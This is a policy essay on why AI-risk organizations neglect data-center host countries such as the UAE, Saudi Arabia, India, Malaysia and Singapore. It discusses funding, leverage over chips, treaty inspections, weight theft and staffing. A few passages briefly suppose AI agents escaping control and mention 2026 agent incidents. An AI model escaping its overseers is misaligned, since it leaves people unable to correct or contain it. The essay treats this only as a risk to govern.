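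Nobody appears to have counted the field's staff by nationality, so the claim about people from these countries is the hardest to check. Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, a series by authors from several developing regions, says that people from these regions are still underrepresented in AI research and policy discussions. Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS was the speaker for Southeast Asia at an event for the series (Brookings, 2025). Counting by headquarters would assign Kraprayoon's work to the United States. Young people are also involved through Encode, a youth group. Its Indian chapter produced Podar (2025), a report on the risks AI poses to the Global South, and the leader of its Saudi chapter signed the report.

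Counts by country also miss people who emigrate to work on AI safety. EA NYU Abu Dhabi's *Technical AI Safety in the United Arab Emirates*, a student guide from the early 2020s, could not find anyone in the country working on technical AI safety. It mainly recommended the field to students prepared to move to countries such as the United States or Britain. Anyone who did so and found work in the field is now counted there. The guide is out of date, since Abu Dhabi researchers have helped build safety tests and G42 has a risk team, but the best-known jobs are still abroad.

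### Six places compared

The usual explanations for the shortage of risk work predict that different countries will get attention. The table describes six places with different combinations of the relevant features. China is included for comparison.

| | AI developers | Is English enough for official meetings? | Government | Clearest engagement on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Several near the frontier | No | Authoritarian | Five organizations, some dialogue with foreign researchers |
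| Singapore | None near the frontier | Yes | Elected, one dominant party | An international research agenda, a funded local hub |
| India | Small | Usually | Democratic | Dialogues and summit events |
| UAE | G42 and TII, behind the frontier | Usually | Authoritarian | G42's safety policy |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, behind the frontier | Sometimes | Authoritarian | Experts for the International AI Safety Report |
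| Brazil | Small | No | Democratic | Two local groups |

Six countries are too few to separate the causes properly, and some causes may work together. But a country that does not fit an explanation is a good reason to doubt that the explanation is the main one.

### Where the laboratories and regulators are

AI risk organizations usually try to influence the companies that build frontier models and the governments that can regulate those companies, so they concentrate on the United States, Britain, the European Union and China.

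The explanation fits most of the table. China has developers near the frontier and gets much more attention from AI risk organizations than India does. In the Gulf, METR and SaferAI worked with G42, which develops its own models. Qatar has no comparable developer, and there is no public sign that an AI risk organization has worked there.

The presence of frontier developers does not explain Singapore, which has none yet has more engagement on catastrophic risk than India or the UAE. Having developers is evidently enough to attract risk organizations, but a country can attract them in other ways. The explanation also depends on developers keeping their important work near their headquarters. OpenAI's staff may remain in San Francisco while some of its models run in Abu Dhabi, and a funder who looks only at where the company is based would overlook Abu Dhabi.

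### How funders find projects

Most of the largest funders look for projects themselves. According to Manifund, Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy usually find grants through their own research. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, does not reply to most proposals, and Astralis, whose staff work from Britain, the United States and Sweden, does not accept unsolicited ones. A grantmaker in London is likely to hear about a promising researcher at Oxford from several colleagues, but may never hear about one in Chennai or Jeddah.

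Funders could reply that anyone may apply, and that too few people in Riyadh or Jakarta do. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for work on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was open to individuals and organizations worldwide. The grant to the ILINA Program also shows that Tallinn's fund will support good applicants far from the usual places.

Lists of rejected applications by country would settle the question, but funders do not publish them. Both accounts are probably partly right, and the causes they describe reinforce each other. A country without funded organizations produces few experienced applicants, and grantmakers then have few people there to ask for recommendations. An open call does little to change this if potential applicants have never heard of the funder.

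Funders could afford a team in India or the Gulf in 2026 without giving up much elsewhere. Coefficient's planned spending on catastrophic risks is more than twice the 2025 total for the two funds, and Tallinn's fund recommended about $63 million in its main round, up from $34 million. Since money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, funders either have not found a team they trust or do not think the work is worth funding.

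### Language and regional knowledge

Few AI risk organizations advertise any expertise in Arabic or Gulf politics, though no one has counted which languages their staff speak. Knowing the local language helps researchers read draft laws, follow local debates and notice when a polite answer is a refusal. A researcher in Saudi Arabia who doesn't know Arabic will depend on the documents and people that the government chooses to present in English.

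But language cannot explain the overall pattern. Officials in India and Malaysia do much of their work in English, yet both countries get little attention. Chinese is at least as hard as Arabic for most English speakers, yet the field has built expertise on China. It funded the Oxford China Policy Lab and works with Concordia AI, a Beijing organization. Organizations develop language skills for countries they have already decided are important, so the shortage of Arabic speakers is mostly a result of the neglect of the Gulf states.

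Lack of regional knowledge is a more serious obstacle than language, even in English-speaking countries. An organization working in India or Malaysia has to know which officials handle data centers, which handle AI safety and how much the state governments decide. A foreign organization can learn this in a few months from a local partner or a former official, so not knowing it explains a slow start better than it explains years of inactivity.

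### Working with authoritarian governments

A safety organization that advises the UAE or Saudi Arabia may make a repressive government look responsible. Toukan (2025) argues in *The Gulf’s AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* that Gulf states have a record of using technology for surveillance and for repression beyond their borders, and that AI without strong safeguards could help them suppress dissent. Their AI rules are mostly voluntary, which she warns can lead to "ethicswashing." SMEX, a regional digital rights group, has similar concerns about facial recognition and predictive software. Vague laws in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait make criticism of the government a crime, according to ECDHR's *Saudi Arabia and Kuwait’s AI Partnership*.

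Some safety measures could make repression worse. Know-your-customer checks give the state a list of who rents computing power, and a system that records every workload could show that a customer works for an exiled opposition group. Repression could also make independent testing much less useful, because a safety researcher employed in Riyadh might not be able to say publicly that a state company's model had failed a test.

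The G42 case shows how an adviser can unintentionally give a company credibility. A chip negotiator or journalist may remember that SaferAI ranked G42's policy third of 12 but forget that SaferAI had helped write it.

These are good reasons for caution, but they explain little about where the field works. The field gives more attention to authoritarian China than to any of the hosts, and little to India and Brazil, which are democracies. METR and SaferAI also helped G42, which they would have refused to do if these concerns were decisive. Some organizations may have stayed out of Saudi Arabia for these reasons, but there seem to be no public statements showing how many.

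The best reply to the concern is that an organization can choose what it helps with. It could advise on preventing the theft of model weights or on whom to call when a model escapes, publish its advice, and decline work on identifying people. The data center operator could keep customer records and release them only under a court order. That would be a weak protection where courts are not independent, so an adviser in the Gulf should be more reluctant to recommend broad monitoring than one in Brazil.

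Taking Gulf money is a separate decision and harder to defend. An organization that depends on Emirati funding would find it hard to say that the Emirati government itself might copy a model. Astralis avoids this problem by refusing money from all governments, major AI companies and those companies' employees. Similarly, Coefficient by default gives away its shares in the AI companies it backs, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. An organization could pay for its Gulf work entirely from non-Gulf sources, because the work costs little enough for a single Western donor to cover.

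### What the hosts want

Host governments often want chips, investment and skills more than advice about catastrophic risk. Abhishek Singh, a lead organizer of the New Delhi summit, told Transformer that the summit's three main goals were to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, present India as a provider of AI services to the world, and widen access to compute, data and algorithms. Safety was not among them. Toukan finds that the Emirati and Saudi national strategies recognize ethical and social concerns but give more weight to the economy.

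The hosts have different priorities, so an outside adviser may need to offer them different kinds of help. A Fudan University typology of the Global South places India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia among countries that seek technological and regulatory independence. It describes the Southeast Asian bloc as balancing outside safety rules against its own needs. Malaysian officials may therefore be open to adapting another country's inspection rules, whereas Indian officials would probably prefer help building their own tests. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, by a Brazilian writer who mapped the region's work on catastrophic risk, likewise calls for Latin Americans to rework Northern frameworks for their own use rather than copy them.

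Low interest from governments makes engagement less rewarding, but it is not unique to these countries. The United States also puts growth first, and AI risk organizations respond by spending more effort there. Singapore wants data centers and investment too, yet it became the region's leader on frontier safety. Priorities can also change quickly, as India's turn toward an AI law in 2026 showed. Digital Watch's *Rapid AI growth tests regulation in the Gulf* reports that Gulf regulators are struggling to keep up with AI's growth and worry about the security risks of relying on foreign technology. Saudi Arabia helped draft the 2026 International AI Safety Report, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*, so at least some of its officials have had to consider loss of control.

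### Someone to work with

Organizations also say that officials are hard to reach without existing contacts. This is true of the Gulf, where a few senior people make the main decisions and governments seldom hold public consultations. An outsider who does not know someone close to Sheikh Tahnoun or Humain's leadership has few other ways to reach the people who decide.

Reaching officials once is easier than it sounds, at least outside the Gulf. AI Safety Connect had ministers on its New Delhi panel, and AI Safety Asia had confirmed a senior Singaporean official, Wan Sie Lee, for its own session while it was still raising the $60,000. Following up is harder, because someone has to be there to answer a ministry's questions the month after a meeting.

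General think tanks maintain regular contact with officials by keeping permanent offices. The Carnegie Endowment has centers for India and the Middle East, whose staff meet officials about many subjects and can raise AI when an opportunity arises. An AI risk organization that visits only for summits lacks this regular contact, but it could fund a specialist at one of these centers.

Whether a country has a local partner explains the differences among the hosts better than its language or type of government does. In Singapore, foreign researchers could work with a public testing center and an interested ministry. In the UAE, METR and SaferAI had G42's responsible AI staff. Dialogues in New Delhi relied on Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation, which know the government well but do not specialize in catastrophic risk, and the results have been less specific. Saudi Arabia, Qatar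 and Thailand have no equally visible partner, and little work seems to have happened there.

The lack of visible partners is partly circular, because a partner may become visible only once foreigners start working with it. But local capacity sometimes comes first, as in Singapore, which had people who understood AI testing before it had a safety institute. Where local capacity doesn't yet exist, an outside funder would have to pay to build it before there is much to show, and that is the kind of grant that funders who rely on familiar names are least likely to make.

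## Whether the gap matters

A shortage of staff and money in these countries matters only if more of either would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The evidence from the cases is mixed, partly because few organizations have tried to engage these countries.

| Country | What the state controls | What it can refuse or demand | Who has engaged it on catastrophic risk | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
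| UAE | Sites, G42's chips, MGX's capital, the 2028 summit | Power, further chips, funding, summit sessions | METR and SaferAI, through G42 | A safety policy for G42's own models |
| Saudi Arabia | Sites, Humain's chips, state capital | Power, funding | The International AI Safety Report, with Saudi experts | None |
| Qatar | Sites, QAI's chips, QIA's capital | Power, funding | Nobody publicly | None |
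| India | Sites, a small public chip pool, a huge market | Grid connections, government contracts, market access | Oxford Martin, AI Safety Connect and others around the summit | Company promises on usage data and language tests |
| Malaysia | Land, power and permits in Johor | Permits, inspections, customer records | AI Safety Connect, AI Safety Asia | None |
| Singapore | Sites, locally registered companies, a testing institute | Permits, company records | Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and other researchers | A shared research agenda |
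| Indonesia and Thailand | Sites | Permits, power | AI Safety Asia, through regional work | None |
| Brazil | Sites, a large market, diplomatic weight | Permits, duties under a future AI law | Nobody publicly, apart from two local groups | None |

### Real, borrowed and announced leverage

India has the most secure leverage over AI companies because it comes from Indian users, whom OpenAI wants whatever Washington decides about chips. In February 2026, companies agreed to India's request for usage data within days, but India has not yet asked them for anything related to catastrophic risk.

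The UAE has also had influence, but mainly on Washington. It won a change in American export rules, which no other host has done. Its influence over OpenAI still rests mostly on announcements, since nobody has confirmed that Stargate UAE is running. MGX's money gave the UAE some soft power over Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic's stock market listing has since reduced that influence.

Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Qatar depend on the United States for much of their leverage. Malaysia can inspect a data center in Johor under its own law, but the site is worth inspecting only while American chips keep arriving. Saudi Arabia's Humain has approval for only a small part of the chips it wants, and Washington could slow deliveries to Qatar in any dispute between the two governments.

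Singapore has little leverage over developers but has achieved more than most of its neighbors. It had competent testers and good relations with both the United States and China, so researchers wanted to come.

These countries therefore have less leverage today than the announcements suggest, which supports the skeptics. The case for engaging them depends more on what they could control in two or three years.

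### Training that moves abroad

If the United States or Europe restricted frontier training, companies might move it to a host country. AI companies use this argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper disputes that safety rules slow companies down so much. OpenAI would gain from lighter rules, but anyone who wants stricter ones should still take the warning seriously, because a limit that applies only in California achieves little if companies can train on spare chips in Abu Dhabi instead.

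Chinese companies have already shown that training can move abroad, though they moved it to get around a shortage of Nvidia chips rather than a safety rule. TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance ran parts of their large training runs on rented clusters in other countries in 2025.

Local opposition gives American companies another reason to build data centers abroad. One survey cited in AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* found that the share of Americans opposed to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in four months. The article reports that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are positioning themselves to take some of the displaced demand. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that several U.S. states are considering moratoriums on construction. Because training does not have to happen near users, a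 company short of American sites could train models in the Gulf and keep its American chips for inference.

Skeptics can reply that Washington would stop the companies from leaving. On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad (Daly and Cooper, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, 2026). *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he singled out a planned site in Finland and had not yet told his own officials about the idea. According to MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026), the threat adds policy risk to $153 billion of planned Gulf projects. But three days after Trump spoke, his Commerce Department promised up to 200,000 chips for American-operated data centers in Qatar. Companies have good reason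 to wait for an actual tax before changing their plans.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants far stricter regulation than Trump does, would also close this exit. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt construction of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passes laws on safety, workers and the environment, and would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws.

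That ban would make relocation much harder, but it would also give hosts a reason to write safety laws. To keep receiving chips, the UAE would need something like the bill's government review of AI products before release. Emirati officials would then want advice from people who know how to test models. The UAE would also need rules comparable to the bill's requirement for union jobs, which Gulf governments would be more reluctant to adopt.

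Relocation is most likely if restrictions apply in only some places. Several American states might refuse new data centers, or the European Union might tighten its rules, while chip shipments to Abu Dhabi continued. Current US rules let eight American companies bring chips into the UAE without a license, and this permission has no end date. Congress would have to change those rules before a national limit on training could work.

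### Access for inspectors

A treaty to limit training would need inspectors inside data centers in the host countries. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American non-profit that wants to stop companies from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely.

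Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover all countries. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The proposed treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents could operate only in monitored facilities. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit calculations a second, and the proposal's cost estimates assume that training uses half a chip's capacity. At that rate, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the 10^24 limit. The 253,000 H100-equivalents planned for the first stage of Stargate UAE would take little more than an hour.

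Smaller hosts would matter more over time. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After three years, a developer could reach the same level with about 4% of the original computation. A treaty that covered only the biggest sites would miss more and more of the dangerous ones.

According to the proposal, inspectors would initially need continuing physical access to the chips because methods for checking them remotely are immature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tools they could use, including cameras, satellite images and checks of building designs for hidden rooms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would reduce the work by first excluding computers that could not support a large training run. None of the campuses planned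 for Abu Dhabi, Jamnagar or Johor would be excluded.

The best argument that the gap doesn't matter comes from the treaty's supporters. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could attract nearly all other states, using security guarantees and access to AI as rewards and sanctions as a last resort. MIRI argues separately that an agreement could work without every country joining if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. In that case, Qatar would sign when the two superpowers told it to, so advocates should spend their time in Washington and Beijing.

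Qatar would probably sign a treaty, but a government that signs under pressure can still delay inspectors. Preparing for inspections would also be cheaper while the sites are under construction. The UAE, for example, is still redesigning its Abu Dhabi campus, so engineers could include cameras and secure inspection rooms in the plans at little cost. Adding them to a running data center would interrupt service to customers. The need for verification is therefore a better reason to talk to data center designers now than to seek treaty promises from ministers.

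### Coalitions of middle powers

Some advocates of a ban on superintelligence want middle powers to act before the superpowers do. One proposed agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with non-members and impose harsher penalties as those countries pursued more dangerous research, up to full economic isolation.

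The nine hosts have about a quarter of the world's people but only about a tenth of its economic output, so they would need a much richer partner, such as the European Union. They would also be vulnerable as founding members, because the United States could deal with each government separately and offer Malaysia or Saudi Arabia chips in return for leaving. Supporters of the plan accept that its members would need to be deeply convinced of the danger of superintelligence. No host government has shown such conviction, and few people are working to persuade these governments.

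Forethought, a research organization, has a less confrontational plan. It expects American companies to build superintelligence in American data centers, and suggests that middle powers bargain with the United States, which needs their help against China. The plan is mainly for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. India could plausibly do the same through Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain alliance. The UAE already bargains this way, though for chips rather than safety.

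A third proposal came from India in July 2026, when the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, released a plan in Geneva for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, including biological weapons and loss of human control. Its main parts include an exchange for reporting incidents and near misses, according to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026). Both the developer and an independent body would have to approve the most dangerous scientific models before release.

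The group argues that states with large markets, financial systems or government purchasing budgets have leverage even if they build no frontier models. This approach suits India better than a plan based on chips, because India could set conditions for government contracts without American permission. However, purchasing rules apply only after a developer has trained a model. They can keep a dangerous model out of an Indian bank, but a thief may already have copied it.

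### Stolen weights and the cost of waiting

Every data center that runs a frontier model gives thieves another chance to copy its weights. Lawfare warns that a company choosing a site in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur purely on price could lose far more in stolen intellectual property than it saves. It highlights the risk in shared buildings, where another tenant might get close enough to tamper with equipment, and notes that American regulators have fewer tools abroad.

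A developer could avoid much of this danger without help from the host. It could keep its most capable model at home, rent a whole building or encrypt the weights. The US government could make such precautions a condition of chip exports, and CNAS (2025) recommended continuing to build secure data centers with the UAE and Saudi Arabia under American safeguards. An organization worried about theft might therefore achieve more by meeting with the Commerce Department than with Gulf governments.

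American safeguards are weak against the host's own intelligence service and have no bearing on which police force answers an alarm. The companies also need local permission for some protections, such as background checks on guards. Because the host government can both threaten security and help improve it, somebody has to talk to it. That could be the developer, whose priorities are commercial, or an American diplomat, who also has trade to discuss.

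One reason to start early is that decisions become harder to change later. Brookings wants the United States to settle its questions about overseas data centers before investments "harden into dependencies" that are costly or impossible to reverse. (Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google has such investments.) Hosts would also find early advice easier to act on. For example, Malaysia's proposed monitoring law would be easier to extend to large training runs now than after it passes.

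Early contact can also be wasted. Officials move to other jobs, and a minister whose country has no dangerous models has little reason to remember a briefing about them. The agent incidents of 2026 did more than any seminar to interest India's government in frontier risks. That is a reasonable argument for preparing good proposals and waiting for the next incident. But in an emergency, an Indian official is more likely to call somebody they already know, and keeping up such a relationship takes little time or money.

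### American control of chips and operators

The main argument against working with hosts is that the United States already governs most of what matters there. It decides who gets the chips, and American companies run many of the largest sites. Richardson and colleagues think Washington could regulate exported chips through their operators, by requiring American companies to keep records, verify what their customers do and enforce rules. Export controls cannot easily do this once a shipment has arrived.

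Events since their data ended in 2024 support the argument. Within a week of the November 2026 chip rule, Malaysia was reviewing shipments and telling its data centers to comply. No AI risk organization has had a comparable effect on any host. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests using the same power for safety, by making access to the latest chips conditional on joining a scheme to regulate frontier AI. One such US rule could do more than separate campaigns in nine host countries.

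But the United States has not used its power this way. Its published terms for the Gulf cover security, customers and diversion to China, and it has dropped the security conditions on new chips for G42. Just Security even predicts that the July rule will increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. If the United States won't ask for safety measures, a host country can require them under its own law, as long as they don't conflict with American conditions.

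This makes work in Washington the better choice for anyone with a real chance of changing chip policy. It is a weaker reason for a specialist in Malaysian law, or an organization with contacts in Delhi, to give up a useful local opportunity and join the many groups already in Washington.

### Where frontier training happens

The Gulf states, India and other hosts look marginal on two measures. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's data. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has 5,427 data centers of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country.

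Poleg's chart, though, sorts models by the developer's country, not by where the models were trained. If OpenAI trained its next model in Abu Dhabi, the chart would count it as American. The chart shows that few countries have frontier developers, but not that those developers train their models in their own countries.

The skeptics have better evidence in Epoch AI's estimate that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A host with 5% of the world's chips may therefore use most of them for recommendation systems and ordinary cloud services. Just Security reported that an unnamed American official suggested in 2025 that the most powerful training facility in 2029 could be in the UAE. This now looks unlikely, because OpenAI's planned campus in New Mexico is projected to be much larger than Stargate UAE by late 2028.

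But running a finished model is also risky. Wherever a model runs, people can misuse it, agents can escape and thieves can copy the weights. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments must control its use as well as further training. One of the main purposes of the Gulf sites is to run models for users in Asia and Africa. The concentration of training in the United States and China therefore weakens the relocation and treaty arguments for the next few years, but it does little to reduce the risk of an emergency at a site that serves users.

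### Whether warnings could start a race

It is hard to explain why advanced AI is dangerous without explaining why it might be powerful. A ruler who hears that superintelligence could disarm every rival may decide to build it first. Forethought's argument, for example, includes a scenario in which the United States produces 99% of the world's output. Forethought wants middle powers to respond by bargaining with Washington, but a Saudi official could see the same scenario as a reason to build a national model.

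Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI facilities probably don't exist today, but that this may change as governments grasp what superintelligence would mean for their power. Gulf governments have the money to try building one. A Saudi speaker at a technology conference in 2025 mentioned a goal of building human-level AI by 2050. Humain's approved chips could supply as much computation in about 31 hours as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Saudi Arabia would then have the hardware to train a model of that class, but it would still need the researchers.

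The best reply is that these governments have already heard about decisive AI. American companies describe it when they raise money, and the Commerce Department praised American leadership in "super intelligence" when it announced Qatar's chips. If risk organizations keep quiet, officials in Riyadh will still hear about AI's power from others, but they will hear less about its danger. There are also few signs of a race so far. Just Security reports that Saudi officials had begun to emphasize applications over training new models even before the war.

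The concern is still a good reason to choose the subject of a first meeting carefully. An adviser can discuss stolen model weights or emergency contacts without discussing which country will become dominant. The choice of subject matters more in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which could pay for a national AI project, than in Malaysia or Thailand.

### What one more person would add

A simple calculation can show how these arguments trade off. Suppose that 1,000 people work on catastrophic risk, that 10 of them work on host countries, and that work on the hosts could affect 5% of the total risk. Returns diminish because the first specialist on India finds easier opportunities than the hundredth.

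If every doubling of staff adds the same amount of value, the value of one more person is proportional to importance divided by existing staff. That is 0.05/10 = 0.005 for the hosts and 0.95/990 = 0.00096 for everywhere else. One more person working on the hosts would therefore add about five times as much value as one more elsewhere.

This assumes that the same effort is equally likely to succeed in both kinds of work. If work on the hosts is a tenth as likely to succeed, the 0.005 falls to 0.0005 and the other work comes out ahead. The two are equal when work on the hosts is about a fifth as likely to succeed.

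| Change to the starting case | Value of one more person on hosts, relative to one elsewhere |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 |
| Hosts have 7% of the importance | 7.5 |
| Hosts have 1% of the importance | 1.0 |
| 100 of the 1,000 staff already work on hosts | 0.5 |
| Work on hosts is a tenth as tractable | 0.5 |
| Value grows with the square root of staff | 0.5 |

Only some of these inputs have real figures. By the September 2025 estimate, about 500 people do policy and other non-technical work on AI safety, but nobody has counted how many of them work on the host countries. If their work is distributed like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, between 5 and 50 of them do, and probably close to 5.

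The 5% for importance is a judgment, but compute gives a rough check. Europe 2031 assumes countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11% of the world's compute at the end of the decade. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil account for about 16 of the nearly 24 gigawatts it lists for the larger projects there. A proportional share of the 11% would be about 7%. Companies may never build some of this capacity, and most of it may not run frontier models. But compute leaves out India's market and the UAE's summit. A figure between 1% and 7% seems defensible, and within that range the hosts are level or ahead if tractability is equal.

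Whether the gap matters therefore depends on tractability, the input with the least evidence. METR and SaferAI helped G42 adopt a pause rule, and Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together, but years of summits produced no frontier safety commitment from India. Work elsewhere is hard too, since the American government rejects global governance of AI and companies rewrite their own policies. A tenth looks too pessimistic for Singapore or the UAE, but it could be right for Qatar, where an outsider has no obvious partner.

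If work on the hosts is half as tractable as work elsewhere, the starting case implies moving staff until about 26 of the 1,000 work on them, only 16 more than now across nine countries. If it is a fifth as tractable, the present 10 is about right. The formula also assumes that the first hire in a country is the most valuable, which is wrong if that person spends a year looking for an official willing to talk. A second specialist in Singapore or Delhi, where partners already exist, could easily achieve more than the first one in Doha.
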